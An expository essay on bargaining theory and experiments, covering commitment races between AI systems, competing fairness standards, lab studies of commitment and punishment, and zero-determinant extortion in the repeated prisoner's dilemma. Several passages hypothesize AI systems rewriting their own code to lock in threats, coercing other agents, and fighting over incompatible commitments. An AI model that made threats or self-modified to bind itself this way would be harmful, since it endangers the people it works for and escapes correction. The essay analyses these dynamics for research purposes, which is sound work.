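So agents that really never yield can cause trouble in negotiations they take no part in, because flexible agents can pose as them. *Bargaining and reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2015), a laboratory test of the model, found that people do imitate stubborn types. An agent that could prove what program it was running would remove the uncertainty that makes this possible. But a flexible agent might not want to, since proving it was flexible would amount to conceding.

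### Commitment races

If the first to commit wins, agents have a reason to commit before they have thought things through. Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. He calls them "cowards" because they give in to credible threats, and "bullies" because they threaten anyone likely to give in.

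In such a race, one agent is ahead of another if the second learns about the first's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commits earlier in clock time. Learning about an opponent can therefore harm an agent, because once it discovers a firm commitment, its best option is to submit. Both agents would gain if they learned more before committing, but each gains individually by committing early, while it still knows little.

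Kokotajlo acknowledges that damaging fights of this kind are fairly rare among people today, but gives reasons to expect worse from advanced AI. People can hardly ever bind themselves for life, but a program could do so by changing its own code. As a toddler, one of his friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and she was lucky that she couldn't make the threat binding. Reputation may also restrain AI systems less if a single threat can be devastating enough to outweigh concern about later ones. He doesn't think disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he first presented his claims as strong but "weakly held."

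His main example is about agents that only want to defend themselves. Two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly, and when they meet years later, they go to war.

### Two standards of fairness

In Kokotajlo's example, one system defines bullying using the Nash bargaining solution and the other using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are well-known formulas for a fair division, and both seem reasonable.

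Suppose A and B can cooperate on a project, and both get 0 if they don't agree. A can receive anything from 0 to 10. B can receive up to 10 as long as A takes no more than 5. Above 5, each extra unit for A lowers B's maximum by two, so B can receive at most 20 − 2*a*, where *a* is A's payoff.

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains. For payoffs to A above 5, that product is *A*(20 − 2*A*), which falls as *A* rises, so the solution gives 5 to A and 10 to B, for a product of 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have received. That maximum is 10 for both sides, so their payoffs must be equal. Solving *A* = 20 − 2*A* gives each about 6.67.

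A and B can reasonably disagree about which solution to use. A prefers Kalai–Smorodinsky and can object that the Nash solution gives B everything B could have hoped for but A only half of what A could have hoped for. B prefers Nash and can reply that moving from Kalai–Smorodinsky to Nash would raise B's payoff by 50 percent while lowering A's by only 25 percent.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | By A's standard | By B's standard |
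|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 5 | 10 | B takes 3.33 too much | Fair |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 6.67 | 6.67 | Fair | A takes 1.67 too much |
| A compromise | 6 | 8 | A gets 0.67 too little | B gets 2 too little |
| Impasse | 0 | 0 | | |

If each side has committed to accept nothing less than what it considers its fair share, no possible deal satisfies both. A sees B demanding an unfair 10 and threatening to walk away from a project that would benefit them both, and B sees A doing the same. Each classes the other as an extortionist and refuses. A gives up 5 to avoid being short by 1.67, and B gives up 6.67 to avoid being short by 3.33. If they also follow the retaliation rule, each treats the other's refusal as an attack and punishes it, so both end up below zero.

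More careful observation wouldn't help them, because they already know all the payoffs and each could describe the other's formula correctly. They would have agreed if each had been willing to accept a seventh less than it considered fair, since A could then have taken 5.71 and B 8.57. But an agent that announces this much tolerance gives others a reason to choose a fairness standard that takes advantage of it.

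### Would capable agents avoid the collision?

Yudkowsky has replied to the worry about commitment races that they happen only between agents that react foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. A sensible driver, in his view, doesn't swerve just because the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel. Throwing it out then gains nothing, so nobody races to do it. (He would have an agent sometimes accept unfair offers, with a carefully calculated probability.)

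How well this works depends on how many agents refuse to swerve and how bad a crash would be. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a driver who can't see the other's choice does worse by going straight if more than about 5 percent of opponents refuse to swerve. Racers who know that this many refuse have no reason to race. If a crash lost each driver 10 instead of 100, the share refusing would have to be about 36 percent to deter them. A racer that wrongly thinks nearly everyone swerves will still race, and will crash into the drivers who refuse.

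Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that the problem would remain even between sensible agents. He grants that a capable agent could avoid some plainly foolish commitments. If A clashed with B only because A had never considered the Nash solution, A could instead follow the policy that a wiser version of itself would have chosen. A could also make its commitments conditional, such as by promising to cooperate if B does.

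But A still has to decide how much its demand should depend on B's. If A gives way whenever B is firm, B has a reason to be firm. So A has a reason to choose a policy that ignores B's decision, and B has the same reason to ignore A's. In effect, they are back to playing Chicken with simultaneous choices. Each will go straight if it is confident enough that the other will swerve, and they could crash because both are that confident.

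DiGiovanni doubts that very capable agents would all reason alike and therefore settle on the same fair demand, because the best way to bargain depends on who else is bargaining. An agent that has mostly dealt with pushovers will have learned different methods from one that has mostly dealt with fanatics, and both may be very capable. Agents may also have to bargain over high stakes long before they are capable enough for their methods to converge. He objects to being confident that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict, though he still expects them to in most cases, partly because more agents will accept fair demands than greedy ones.

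Yudkowsky and DiGiovanni both think an agent should avoid rewarding bullies, but they disagree about how other agents will react. Yudkowsky expects other capable agents to see that bullying won't be rewarded and stop, while DiGiovanni thinks some will have made themselves unable to change course in response. DiGiovanni's argument seems stronger for bounded agents, since they can't count on predicting each other well.

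Yudkowsky has also proposed a way to limit the losses. Each side starts from the division it considers fair and prepares a list of fallback deals, each worse than that division for itself and slightly worse for the other side. In the example above, A might work down from (6.67, 6.67) and B from (5, 10) until both lists reach (4.8, 6.4). Both do much better than at an impasse. But A gets a bit less than the 5 it would have had by accepting B's standard, and B gets a bit less than the 6.67 it would have had by accepting A's, so neither gains by adopting a more selfish idea of fairness.

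DiGiovanni agrees that this procedure works if both sides adopt it, but one of them may decline. He imagines a friendly AI facing a hostile one called Clippy. Clippy refuses to take part because it is confident that the friendly AI will back down without the procedure, and it doesn't mind conflict very much. It also expects the friendly AI to demand more once a costly fight is ruled out. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which is hard to verify.

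DiGiovanni's later essay *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes the situation more generally. Two AI agents each choose a program to bargain for them, and the programs then exchange demands. Before settling on a program, an agent can commit to part of one, such as never accepting less than half. It can also keep thinking, or open or close a channel for learning what the other agent has committed to. One simple program demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if the two disagree, as it would against an agent that insists on 60 percent.

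An agent might have a good reason to close its channel. Suppose it is working on a sophisticated, fair program but can't commit to it yet. The other side might be tempted to make a greedy commitment now if that commitment could reach the agent. Closing the channel shows that such a commitment would have no influence. But the other agent can also close its channel, and then each may commit without knowing what the other has done.

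Most of the earlier models assume an equilibrium, in which each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy. DiGiovanni drops that assumption because two new AI systems that have never met may be wrong about each other. This possibility makes Abreu and Gul's estimates of delay less reliable for such systems. Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 result is less affected because it relies on iterated dominance, which requires only that both sides are rational, know this about each other, and so on. DiGiovanni's model also leaves out private information and reputation, and it does not estimate how often the agents would fight.

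It treats incompatible demands as a complete failure to agree, so even a small difference can leave both sides with nothing. A reader's comment on the essay suggests a gentler commitment, in which each side insists on 51 percent but punishes the other only in proportion to how far the result falls short. By the commenter's calculation, two such agents would each end up with 47 percent. Their disagreement would lose them 6 percent of the total, while two agents rigidly committed to 51 percent would lose all of it.

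## Experiments with people on commitment and retaliation

In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, two bargainers who lose little by committing to a demand both demand everything, and the more reliable their commitments are, the more often both get nothing. Miettinen later helped run an experiment in which people could make similar commitments, and they mostly asked for half.

### Commitments to an equal split

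Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, paired 288 students in Jena, Germany, and had each pair divide 12 euros. A third of the students played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the proposer made an offer without knowing the smallest amount the responder would accept. In a second version, the responder could commit to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In a third version, both players could commit. They chose their minimums at the same time and then learned each other's.

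Nobody could take back a commitment. If the two minimums added up to more than 12 euros, or the responder rejected the offer, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and faced a new opponent in each. After each round, each player learned what the other had done and whether they had a deal.

If the students cared only about money, a responder who alone could commit would demand 10 euros, and the proposer would settle for the 2 euros she could get anyway. The prediction is the same when both can commit, because only the responder should do so. A proposer who waits can match whatever minimum the responder has chosen, while committing would gain her nothing and risk a clash.

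No responder demanded 10 euros, and most asked for about 6. When proposers could commit, they also committed to about half. When only responders could commit, roughly a fifth of them kept asking for more than 6 euros, and proposers partly learned to give in. When both could commit, such demands became rarer. By the late rounds, almost all the minimums on both sides were 5 or 6 euros, and nearly every pair reached a deal.

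In the last round, agreement was 26 percentage points more likely with two commitments than in the ordinary game, and 21 points more likely when only the responder could commit. With two commitments, responders by then earned about 2.40 euros more per round than in the ordinary game, while proposers' earnings were about the same in both games. The extra money came from deals that would otherwise have failed.

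So two people who commit themselves at the same moment can still reach an agreement, even if neither can back down. But the experiment made agreement easier than it often is elsewhere.

An equal split of the 12 euros is an obvious thing to ask for. Another reasonable split would give the proposer the 2 euros he would get from an impasse and divide the remaining 10 equally, leaving the proposer with 7 euros and the responder with 5. A proposer committed to 7 and a responder committed to 6 would not have reached a deal. The students avoided this problem because very few proposers held out for the extra euro.

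Both players also knew exactly how much money there was to divide. If a proposer had thought there were 16 euros and committed to asking for half, she would have asked for 8 of the actual 12, and a responder who asked for a fair 6 would have got nothing.

The students could also learn from one round to the next. Someone whose demand for 8 euros failed in the third round had lost only a few euros and could ask for 6 in the fourth. Because everyone played against many people from the same group and saw what they had asked for, a convention could spread.

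The students' motives may also have mattered. Responders who could commit were less greedy than proposers in the ordinary game, even though their positions were almost mirror images, so dislike of unequal payoffs can't fully explain the results. Chlaß and Miettinen think people care about how much choice they leave each other. A responder who commits to 9 euros leaves the proposer almost nothing to decide and invites spite. One who commits to 6 rules out an unfair offer without making one herself. An agent designed only to maximize its own share would ignore how much choice it left the other side, so two such agents might not settle on half even under these conditions.

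### When there are two fair divisions

*Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) describes an experiment that Roth and Malouf ran in 1979, in which agreement was harder to reach. Pairs of players had until a deadline to divide the chance of winning a prize, and could exchange messages and proposals by computer. When both stood to win the same amount, they always split the chances equally.

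In some pairs, however, one player's prize was three times as large as the other's. Suppose the prizes were $5 and $15. Equal chances would give the players average winnings of $2.50 and $7.50. A 75 percent chance for the player with the smaller prize would give them $3.75 each on average. Agreements clustered around these two divisions. Pairs tended to agree close to the deadline, and some never agreed.

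These players could still argue and give way up to the last minute. If the one with the smaller prize had committed to 75 percent and the other to 50, their demands would have added up to 125 percent and both would have won nothing. Unequal prizes are enough to create the same problem as the clash between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

### Leaving room to back down

The students in Jena could make only unbreakable commitments. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, Chen, Wang and Zong (2023) let responders decide how binding their commitments would be. A responder named a minimum offer and a penalty she would pay if she accepted less. Suppose her minimum is $6. If the penalty is $2, she still gains $3 by accepting $5, so the proposer has little reason to respect the minimum. If the penalty is $6, accepting $5 would leave her worse off than refusing, so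 the minimum is credible.

Proposers were more likely to give in and offer more when the penalty was high enough to make the commitment fully credible. Even so, fewer than 40 percent of responders chose such a penalty. Women and people who disliked inequality were especially likely to choose a weaker one.

One explanation is that responders wanted to leave room for a deal in case the proposer had also committed. To check this, Chen and colleagues told some responders the smallest share the proposer would accept. Responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew this minimum, so fear of a clash probably did not hold them back.

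In the Jena experiment, by contrast, responders asked for slightly less, by about a third of a euro, when proposers could commit too. Still, both experiments suggest that people choose their demands mainly by what seems fair or comfortable to them and only slightly by what the other side has committed to. This works well if the two sides have the same idea of fairness, but if they don't, they may fail to agree even when they know about the other side's commitment.

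People can also commit by sending someone else to bargain, as in Schelling's example of an agent with a spending limit. Fershtman and Gneezy tested this in 2001 with delegates in an ultimatum game. Chlaß and Miettinen report that sending a delegate helped whichever side did it, as long as the other side could see the delegate's incentives. Only one side at a time could cause an impasse this way, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when two rigid delegates meet.

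### Copying a robot that never yields

In Abreu and Gul's model, flexible bargainers gain by pretending to be stubborn. Embrey and colleagues tested the model by adding computer players with a fixed demand. Two players each named a demand, and if the demands were incompatible, they held out until one conceded. Players didn't know whether their opponent was a person or a computer. People made the computers' demand more often than they did when all the players were human. Many still asked for half, and some asked for only a third, apparently to avoid a fight. Disputes lasted longer than the model predicts.

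Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested whether being able to walk away would stop this pretense. They ran 2,180 games with 392 students in Norway and Denmark. Players took turns making offers, and the money shrank by 10 percent after every round. In some sessions, each player had a 25 percent chance of facing a robot that always insisted on 70 percent. In some sessions, a player could also end the game, which gave each side a third of the money left.

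A player who believes she is facing a robot will take the third, because the robot would leave her only 30 percent. Someone who imitates the robot therefore gets a third as well, and would have done better by making a reasonable offer. The results below exclude the robots' demands and any delays in games with robots.

| Robots among the opponents? | Can players walk away? | People who opened by demanding over two thirds | Average delay |
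|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 45% | 1.6 rounds |
| Yes | Yes | 13% | 0.3 rounds |
| No | No | 11% | about 1 round |
| No | Yes | 10% | under half a round |

When players couldn't walk away, introducing robots raised the share of the money lost by all-human pairs by about 6 percentage points. This is direct evidence of the indirect harm that Abreu and Gul's model predicts. Without robots, the option to walk away made almost no difference to opening demands, probably because the players had no common idea of what an immovable bargainer would ask for.

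Embarrassment didn't discourage imitation either. In another set of games, players learned afterward whether their opponent had been a person or a robot, and they copied the robots just as often.

Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 13 percent of the students were stubborn themselves, because they demanded more than two thirds even when this nearly always drove the other player away. That is at least twice the 5 percent in the earlier example of Abreu and Gul's model. Some of these students may have been confused rather than stubborn, but in the sessions without robots or a way out, half of those who opened with such a demand made another at their next turn.

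Letting players walk away shortened disputes but saved no money overall. When robots were present and players could leave, pairs of people lost 11 percent of the money on average, and over four fifths of this loss came from players leaving. They often left when staying would have paid more. In the sessions without robots, the average demand that made someone leave at once was 61 percent, so these players typically turned down 39 percent to take 33. Leaving gave both sides the same amount, and Heggedal and colleagues think that many players preferred this to a larger but unequal share. People who insist on a fair split can therefore lose money even when they have a decent alternative.

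### Gates on a one-lane road

Players in these experiments could refuse a deal but had no separate means of attack. Deutsch and Krauss gave players a way to attack each other in *The Effect of Threat upon Interpersonal Bargaining* (1960). Two people each ran a trucking company, Acme or Bolt, and earned 60 cents a trip minus a cent for every second on the road. The shortest route for both included a one-lane stretch, which they had to cross in opposite directions. Each also had a longer route, but it took so long that they lost money on it.

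The sensible solution was to take turns. In some pairs, Acme also controlled a gate that could close the short route to Bolt, and in others each company had a gate. The players could not talk to each other. These were their average totals after 20 trips:

| Who had a gate | Acme | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | +$1.22 | +$0.81 |
| Acme only | −$1.19 | −$2.87 |
| Both | −$4.07 | −$4.69 |

Acme's gate hurt both Bolt and Acme. The bottom row, where Bolt also had a gate and could answer a blockade with a blockade, is the most relevant to the retaliation rule. Bolt lost about $1.80 more there than in the row above, but it should have done better if being able to retaliate had deterred Acme.

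The money was imaginary, however, and people with nothing real to lose may care more about beating their opponent than about the score. Bolt's players also had no way to announce a policy, so they could show that they would retaliate only by doing it, which hurts a player more than any other way of building a reputation.

### Punishment between two players

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, tested retaliation with real money in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some participants could only cooperate or defect, while others could also pay 1 unit to take 4 away from their partner. This third option resembles the retaliation rule because the player pays to do harm, whereas a player who answers defection with defection mostly just stops helping.

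The option to punish increased cooperation but did not raise average earnings, because the punishments used up the gains from the extra cooperation. People who punished more also tended to earn less. According to Harvard's *Punishment doesn't earn rewards* (2008), the five highest earners among the 104 students who took part never punished anyone.

The link between punishing and low earnings may partly reflect bad luck. A student who happened to meet uncooperative partners would have earned less and had more reason to punish. The comparison of average earnings is more reliable because it doesn't depend on who chose to punish. It suggests that retaliation can change people's behavior without raising their average earnings.

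*When Punishment Pays*, a theoretical study, argues that these results do not generalize. In the experiment, a player who punished had to give up the chance to cooperate in that round, whereas in most studies punishment is a separate step. Two players also don't need a special punishment, since either can respond to a defection by defecting. Punishment becomes useful in larger groups, because a member who stops cooperating there hurts everyone, including those who did nothing wrong.

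This is a good reason not to apply the result to whole societies. But the furniture chain and the lamp maker are two parties, and so are Alice and Bob. If withdrawing cooperation is enough of a penalty between two parties, the chain can stop ordering lamps from a supplier that cheats it and doesn't need to cancel other orders at a loss.

In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong players with weak ones to test whether retaliation works better for a much stronger player. Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishing them did not increase cooperation further. Under some conditions, punishment made them more likely to defect again and retaliate.

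### Punishment in groups

Experimenters usually study punishment in larger groups with a public goods game. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each, and every token they put into a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32. If one keeps her tokens while the others contribute theirs, she ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. Contributing is best for the group, but each person does better by keeping her own tokens.

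Many experiments have found that people will pay to punish free riders and that contributions then rise. The only change in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) was that people who had been punished could punish back, which they did about a quarter of the time. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish. An earlier version of the study, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports this both for groups that stayed together and for groups whose members changed.

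The threat of retaliation deterred contributors here from punishing free riders. A supporter of the retaliation rule would want only extortionists to fear it, but people with honest complaints may fear it just as much. If the furniture chain becomes known for hitting back at anyone who hurts it, suppliers may hesitate to enforce their contracts when the chain is at fault.

The breakdown isn't inevitable. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, the same people played together repeatedly under fixed identifiers, so they could track who was who. Contributions and earnings were higher when players could communicate, with or without counter-punishment. The chance to hit back did not reduce cooperation compared with earlier results from games without counter-punishment. Perhaps people who can explain a punishment, or complain about one, have less need to answer it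 with another.

### Does punishment pay in the long run?

Short experiments could make punishment look worse than it is, because punishing lowers earnings immediately while the cooperation it encourages may last for many rounds. Gächter, Renner and Sefton tested this in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), in which groups of three played a public goods game for either 10 or 50 rounds. Groups that could punish earned less than groups that couldn't over 10 rounds, but more over 50. In the longer game, once members expected punishment for free riding, they contributed, so little punishment was needed.

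*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* found a similar pattern over 40 rounds. In the early rounds, groups with costly punishment earned significantly less than groups whose members could only express disapproval. They also earned less than groups that could do neither, but that difference was only marginally significant. Earnings then rose steadily in the groups with costly punishment, stayed flat in the groups without any sanctions, and fell in those that could only express disapproval publicly.

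These results are the strongest experimental evidence in favor of retaliation. They show that a player's losses in the first few conflicts are a poor measure of a punishment policy's value. In a relationship that lasts for years, the benefits of a reputation for punishing bad behavior could be many times greater than those early losses.

But free riders in Gächter, Renner and Sefton's games had no separate stage in which to punish back, whereas extortionists can usually retaliate. Engelmann and Nikiforakis had groups play for 30 rounds, and in one treatment they gave members wide freedom over whom to punish and when, so members could take revenge for a punishment. Punishment again raised earnings above those of groups without it when nobody could take revenge, but groups whose members could take revenge showed no such gain over time.

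So a long relationship seems to help mainly when punishment ends the dispute. A court's judgment usually ends it, and a penalty clause that both sides have signed may too, but retaliation against someone who also has a retaliation rule does not.

### Punishing moves that nobody intended

Free riders in these games really had kept their money, whereas *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) studied games in which some apparent offenses were accidents. Its 384 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and in most sessions the computer reversed a player's choice one time in eight. The other player saw only the resulting move and couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

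After each round, the game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing, so games lasted eight rounds on average. Over eight rounds, a partner who always means to cooperate has about a 66 percent chance of defecting by accident at least once. Anyone who retaliates at the first defection will therefore probably punish an innocent partner before the game ends. The chance that two particular moves in a row are both errors is 1 in 64.

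Many participants seemed to understand this. When cooperation paid well enough to be worth sustaining, they often used lenient strategies, ignoring a first defection and punishing only after a second or third. Many also forgave, trying to return to cooperation after punishing. The highest-earning strategies in these conditions were also lenient.

The retaliation rule allows neither leniency nor forgiveness, which have different effects. Generous tit-for-tat is forgiving but still punishes many accidents. A lenient player waits for more evidence before retaliating, which is closer to Baliga and colleagues' advice to retaliate only after a strong warning.

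An error rate of one in eight is high for delivery records or bank transfers, but it may be low for guesses about why a shipment is late or who was behind a cyberattack. Leniency also works best when a single offense does limited damage. A player who loses a few points can wait to see what happens next, but a company whose supplier has just ruined its busiest month may not have that chance.

### From small stakes to fixed policies

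The students in Jena earned a median of 11 euros each, so refusing every unfair offer would have cost the median student little. It is unclear whether larger stakes would make impasses more or less common. Someone who turns down 4 euros out of 12 might accept $40,000 out of $120,000, which would make impasses rarer. But a government or company with a lot at stake has more reason to prepare a commitment in advance, and backing down would embarrass more people.

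The length of the commitments matters more for the blanket policy. Each commitment in Jena lasted only one round, and agreement became more common as students changed their demands between rounds. An agent with a fixed rule can't make that adjustment. If half the students had been bound to their first demand for all 16 rounds, those who first asked for 8 euros would have kept failing to reach agreement with everyone who wanted 6. The robots that always insisted on 70 percent come closest to a fixed policy, and people responded to them partly by becoming more stubborn.

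Most of the experiments also leave out extortion. Only the players with a gate could threaten a separate harm to get their way. The proposer in an ultimatum game threatens nothing worse than no deal, so we can't infer from a responder's refusal of a low offer how she would answer a blackmailer who could ruin her.

Anonymity in the laboratory probably makes firm policies look worse than they are. In Jena, students faced a new opponent each time, who had no record of their past behavior, so a reputation for firmness could not deter anyone. Such data would show the losses from a firm policy but not the threats that a well-known one prevents.

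An experiment could test this more directly by letting each participant choose a rule for the whole session and showing it to every opponent before they bargain. Some participants would need to be able to make costly threats, and a few demands that look like threats would need to be honest claims. Researchers could then compare people who chose never to yield, people who also chose to retaliate, and people who stayed free to change their minds.

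## Learning agents in repeated games

In a repeated game, a player can extort a partner without making a demand. She cooperates a little less often than he does and chooses her replies so that he still earns more by cooperating than by resisting. He learns this by trial and error. The never-yield rule is hard to apply here because there is no demand to refuse.

Suppose Alice and Bob play the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, for the same points. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that Alice can tie her average score to Bob's whatever he does:

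*s*_X − *P* = χ(*s*_Y − *P*)

Here *s*_X is Alice's average score, *s*_Y is Bob's, and *P* is the 1 point each player gets when both defect. The extortion factor χ sets how much more Alice gains from cooperation than Bob does. If χ is 3, Alice gets 3 points above *P* for every point Bob gets above it.

### How the strategy works

Alice only has to remember the last round. Her strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, *p*₁ to *p*₄, one for each way that round could have gone. The last column gives the probabilities for χ = 3.

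| Last round | Share of all rounds | Alice's points | Bob's points | Chance that Alice cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | *v*₁ | 3 | 3 | 11/13 |
| Only Alice cooperated | *v*₂ | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Only Bob cooperated | *v*₃ | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | *v*₄ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Over a long game, Alice cooperates in a share *v*₁ + *v*₂ of the rounds. Her probabilities also determine this share, which must therefore equal *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄. Subtracting one from the other gives

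(*p*₁ − 1)*v*₁ + (*p*₂ − 1)*v*₂ + *p*₃*v*₃ + *p*₄*v*₄ = 0

Bob can change how often each outcome occurs, but he can't make this equation false. So Alice chooses her probabilities to make the four coefficients proportional to (her points − 1) − 3(Bob's points − 1), which equals −4, −13, 7 and 0 for the four outcomes. Dividing these values by 26 gives coefficients that correspond to valid probabilities, the ones in the table. With those probabilities, the equation makes that expression average zero, as Alice wanted. Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, which is why these strategies are called "zero-determinant."

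They also proved that Bob gains nothing from a longer memory or from changing his behavior quickly. Alice can fix the relation between the two scores or, with a different strategy, set Bob's score anywhere between 1 and 3, but she can't set her own.

### The price of refusing

If Bob always cooperates, Alice cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and he averages about 1.91 points a round while she averages about 3.73. If he always defects, Alice soon defects too and never returns to cooperating, so both average 1 point in the long run. Refusing to cooperate lowers Bob's average by 0.91 points a round and Alice's by 2.73.

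Bob loses less by refusing when Alice demands a larger share. With χ = 10, Bob gets only 1.31 if he cooperates and Alice gets 4.13, so if he refuses, he loses 0.31 and she loses 3.13. Alice has to leave him some reason to cooperate, which limits how much she can take.

Whether Bob should refuse depends on how likely Alice is to change her strategy. Suppose χ is 3, the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and Alice may switch to fair play after 100 rounds of mutual defection. If Bob plans to resist for 100 rounds and then give in, resisting is worthwhile if the chance that she switches is above about 9 percent. If his policy is never to give in, the chance must be above about 50 percent, because if she doesn't switch, he loses 0.91 in every round compared with giving in. But if Alice knows that he will give in after 100 rounds, she can wait until he does.

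Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of partner. An "evolutionary" player adjusts his behavior to raise his own score without considering that Alice might change her strategy. In their simulations with χ = 5, such a player took small steps toward higher scores and always ended up cooperating fully, scoring about 1.59 points to Alice's 3.94. A player who knows that Alice can change her strategy is in an ultimatum game. He may refuse in the hope of a better offer, but refusing achieves nothing if she has already fixed her strategy.

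This is milder than Alice threatening to wipe out Bob's savings. Here, at worst she stops cooperating, which leaves him no worse off than if they had never cooperated. It resembles hard bargaining over the gains from trade, so someone who wants to refuse only genuine extortion might reasonably accept a payoff of 1.91.

### People facing extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 people in Germany each play 60 rounds against a computer program. Half faced one of two extortionate programs, the stronger of which used χ = 3. The others faced a generous program, which also linked the two scores but never tried to earn more than its partner. The participants weren't told whether they were playing a person or a computer.

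The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played against. But people cooperated with them in only 34 percent of rounds, compared with 68 percent for the generous programs, so the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion never cooperated, compared with only 1 of the 30 people facing a generous program.

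Against the stronger extortioner, cooperating in 10 percent fewer rounds cost a person about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the participants said afterward that they cared about equality. But their resistance couldn't earn them anything, because the programs never changed their strategies. A program that adjusted its strategy to increase its earnings might have become more generous in response.

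Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) reached a different result in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. An earlier version, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), suggests that the people in the German experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn. Chen and Fu (2023) write in *Outlearning extortioners* that people may also give up sooner when they know they face a preprogrammed computer. This would be sensible, since resisting a machine that can't change is pointless.

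Some human extortioners don't change either. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for being more competitive. Their partners often defected in protest, but the extortioners were no more cooperative in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. They earned less than generous players in the game itself and came out ahead only because of the bonus. As in the earlier case where Bob's rival pays Alice to ruin him, refusal failed because the extortioner had another source of reward.

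Unequal power also helps extortioners. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, powerful players who extorted their partners earned 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. The partners of extortioners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other, but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

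### Making extortion unprofitable

Chen and Fu looked for fixed strategies that would give an extortioner a reason to become fair. They call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner who plays against it earns less whenever she raises χ.

One of their examples is a generous strategy that imposes a relation of its own. Suppose Bob always cooperates after a round in which both cooperated or in which he alone defected. He cooperates an eighth of the time after Alice alone defected, and a quarter of the time after both defected. By the same algebra as before, this makes his average fall short of 3 by twice as much as hers:

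*s*_Y − 3 = 2(*s*_X − 3)

Both relations must hold, so *s*_X = (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1), which falls as χ rises. The table gives Alice's long-run average first.

| χ | Bob always cooperates | Bob is unbending | Bob always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.11, 1.22 | 1.00, 1.00 |
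| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 | 1.00, 1.00 |

With χ = 3, Bob scores 0.51 less per round with the unbending strategy than he would by always cooperating, a little over half of what he loses by always defecting. The unbending strategy also gives Alice a better reason to change, because every reduction in χ raises her score until both get 3. If Bob always defects, she gets 1 however fair she becomes, so she learns nothing from lowering χ. A never-yield rule could have the same effect as the unbending strategy if Bob started cooperating as soon as Alice became fair, but he would have to notice that she had.

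The payoffs matter too. Suppose each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 3. In this harsher game, Chen and Fu show that Pavlov, the strategy of switching moves after a poor result, outscores any extortioner. With χ = 3, Alice, the extortioner, averages about −0.52 and Bob, playing Pavlov, about −0.17. Her strategy holds her score at three times his, so when he loses, she loses three times as much. But Bob would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees him at least 0.

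### Who adapts to whom

Press and Dyson assume that Alice's strategy is fixed and Bob learns. Chen and Fu mostly assume the reverse. If both strategies are fixed, with Alice extorting at χ = 3 and Bob playing the unbending strategy above, Alice's average payoff stays at 2.20 and Bob's at 1.40 indefinitely. Two fixed extortioners each end up with 1.

If both players learn, the slower one has the advantage. Hilbe and colleagues note that extortioners need to stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their partners do. This is much like a commitment race, where the slower learner is the driver who has thrown out the steering wheel. Chen and Fu modeled two players who adapt at different speeds and found that unbending players could bring about fairness even when they learned quickly, as long as they stayed somewhat unbending.

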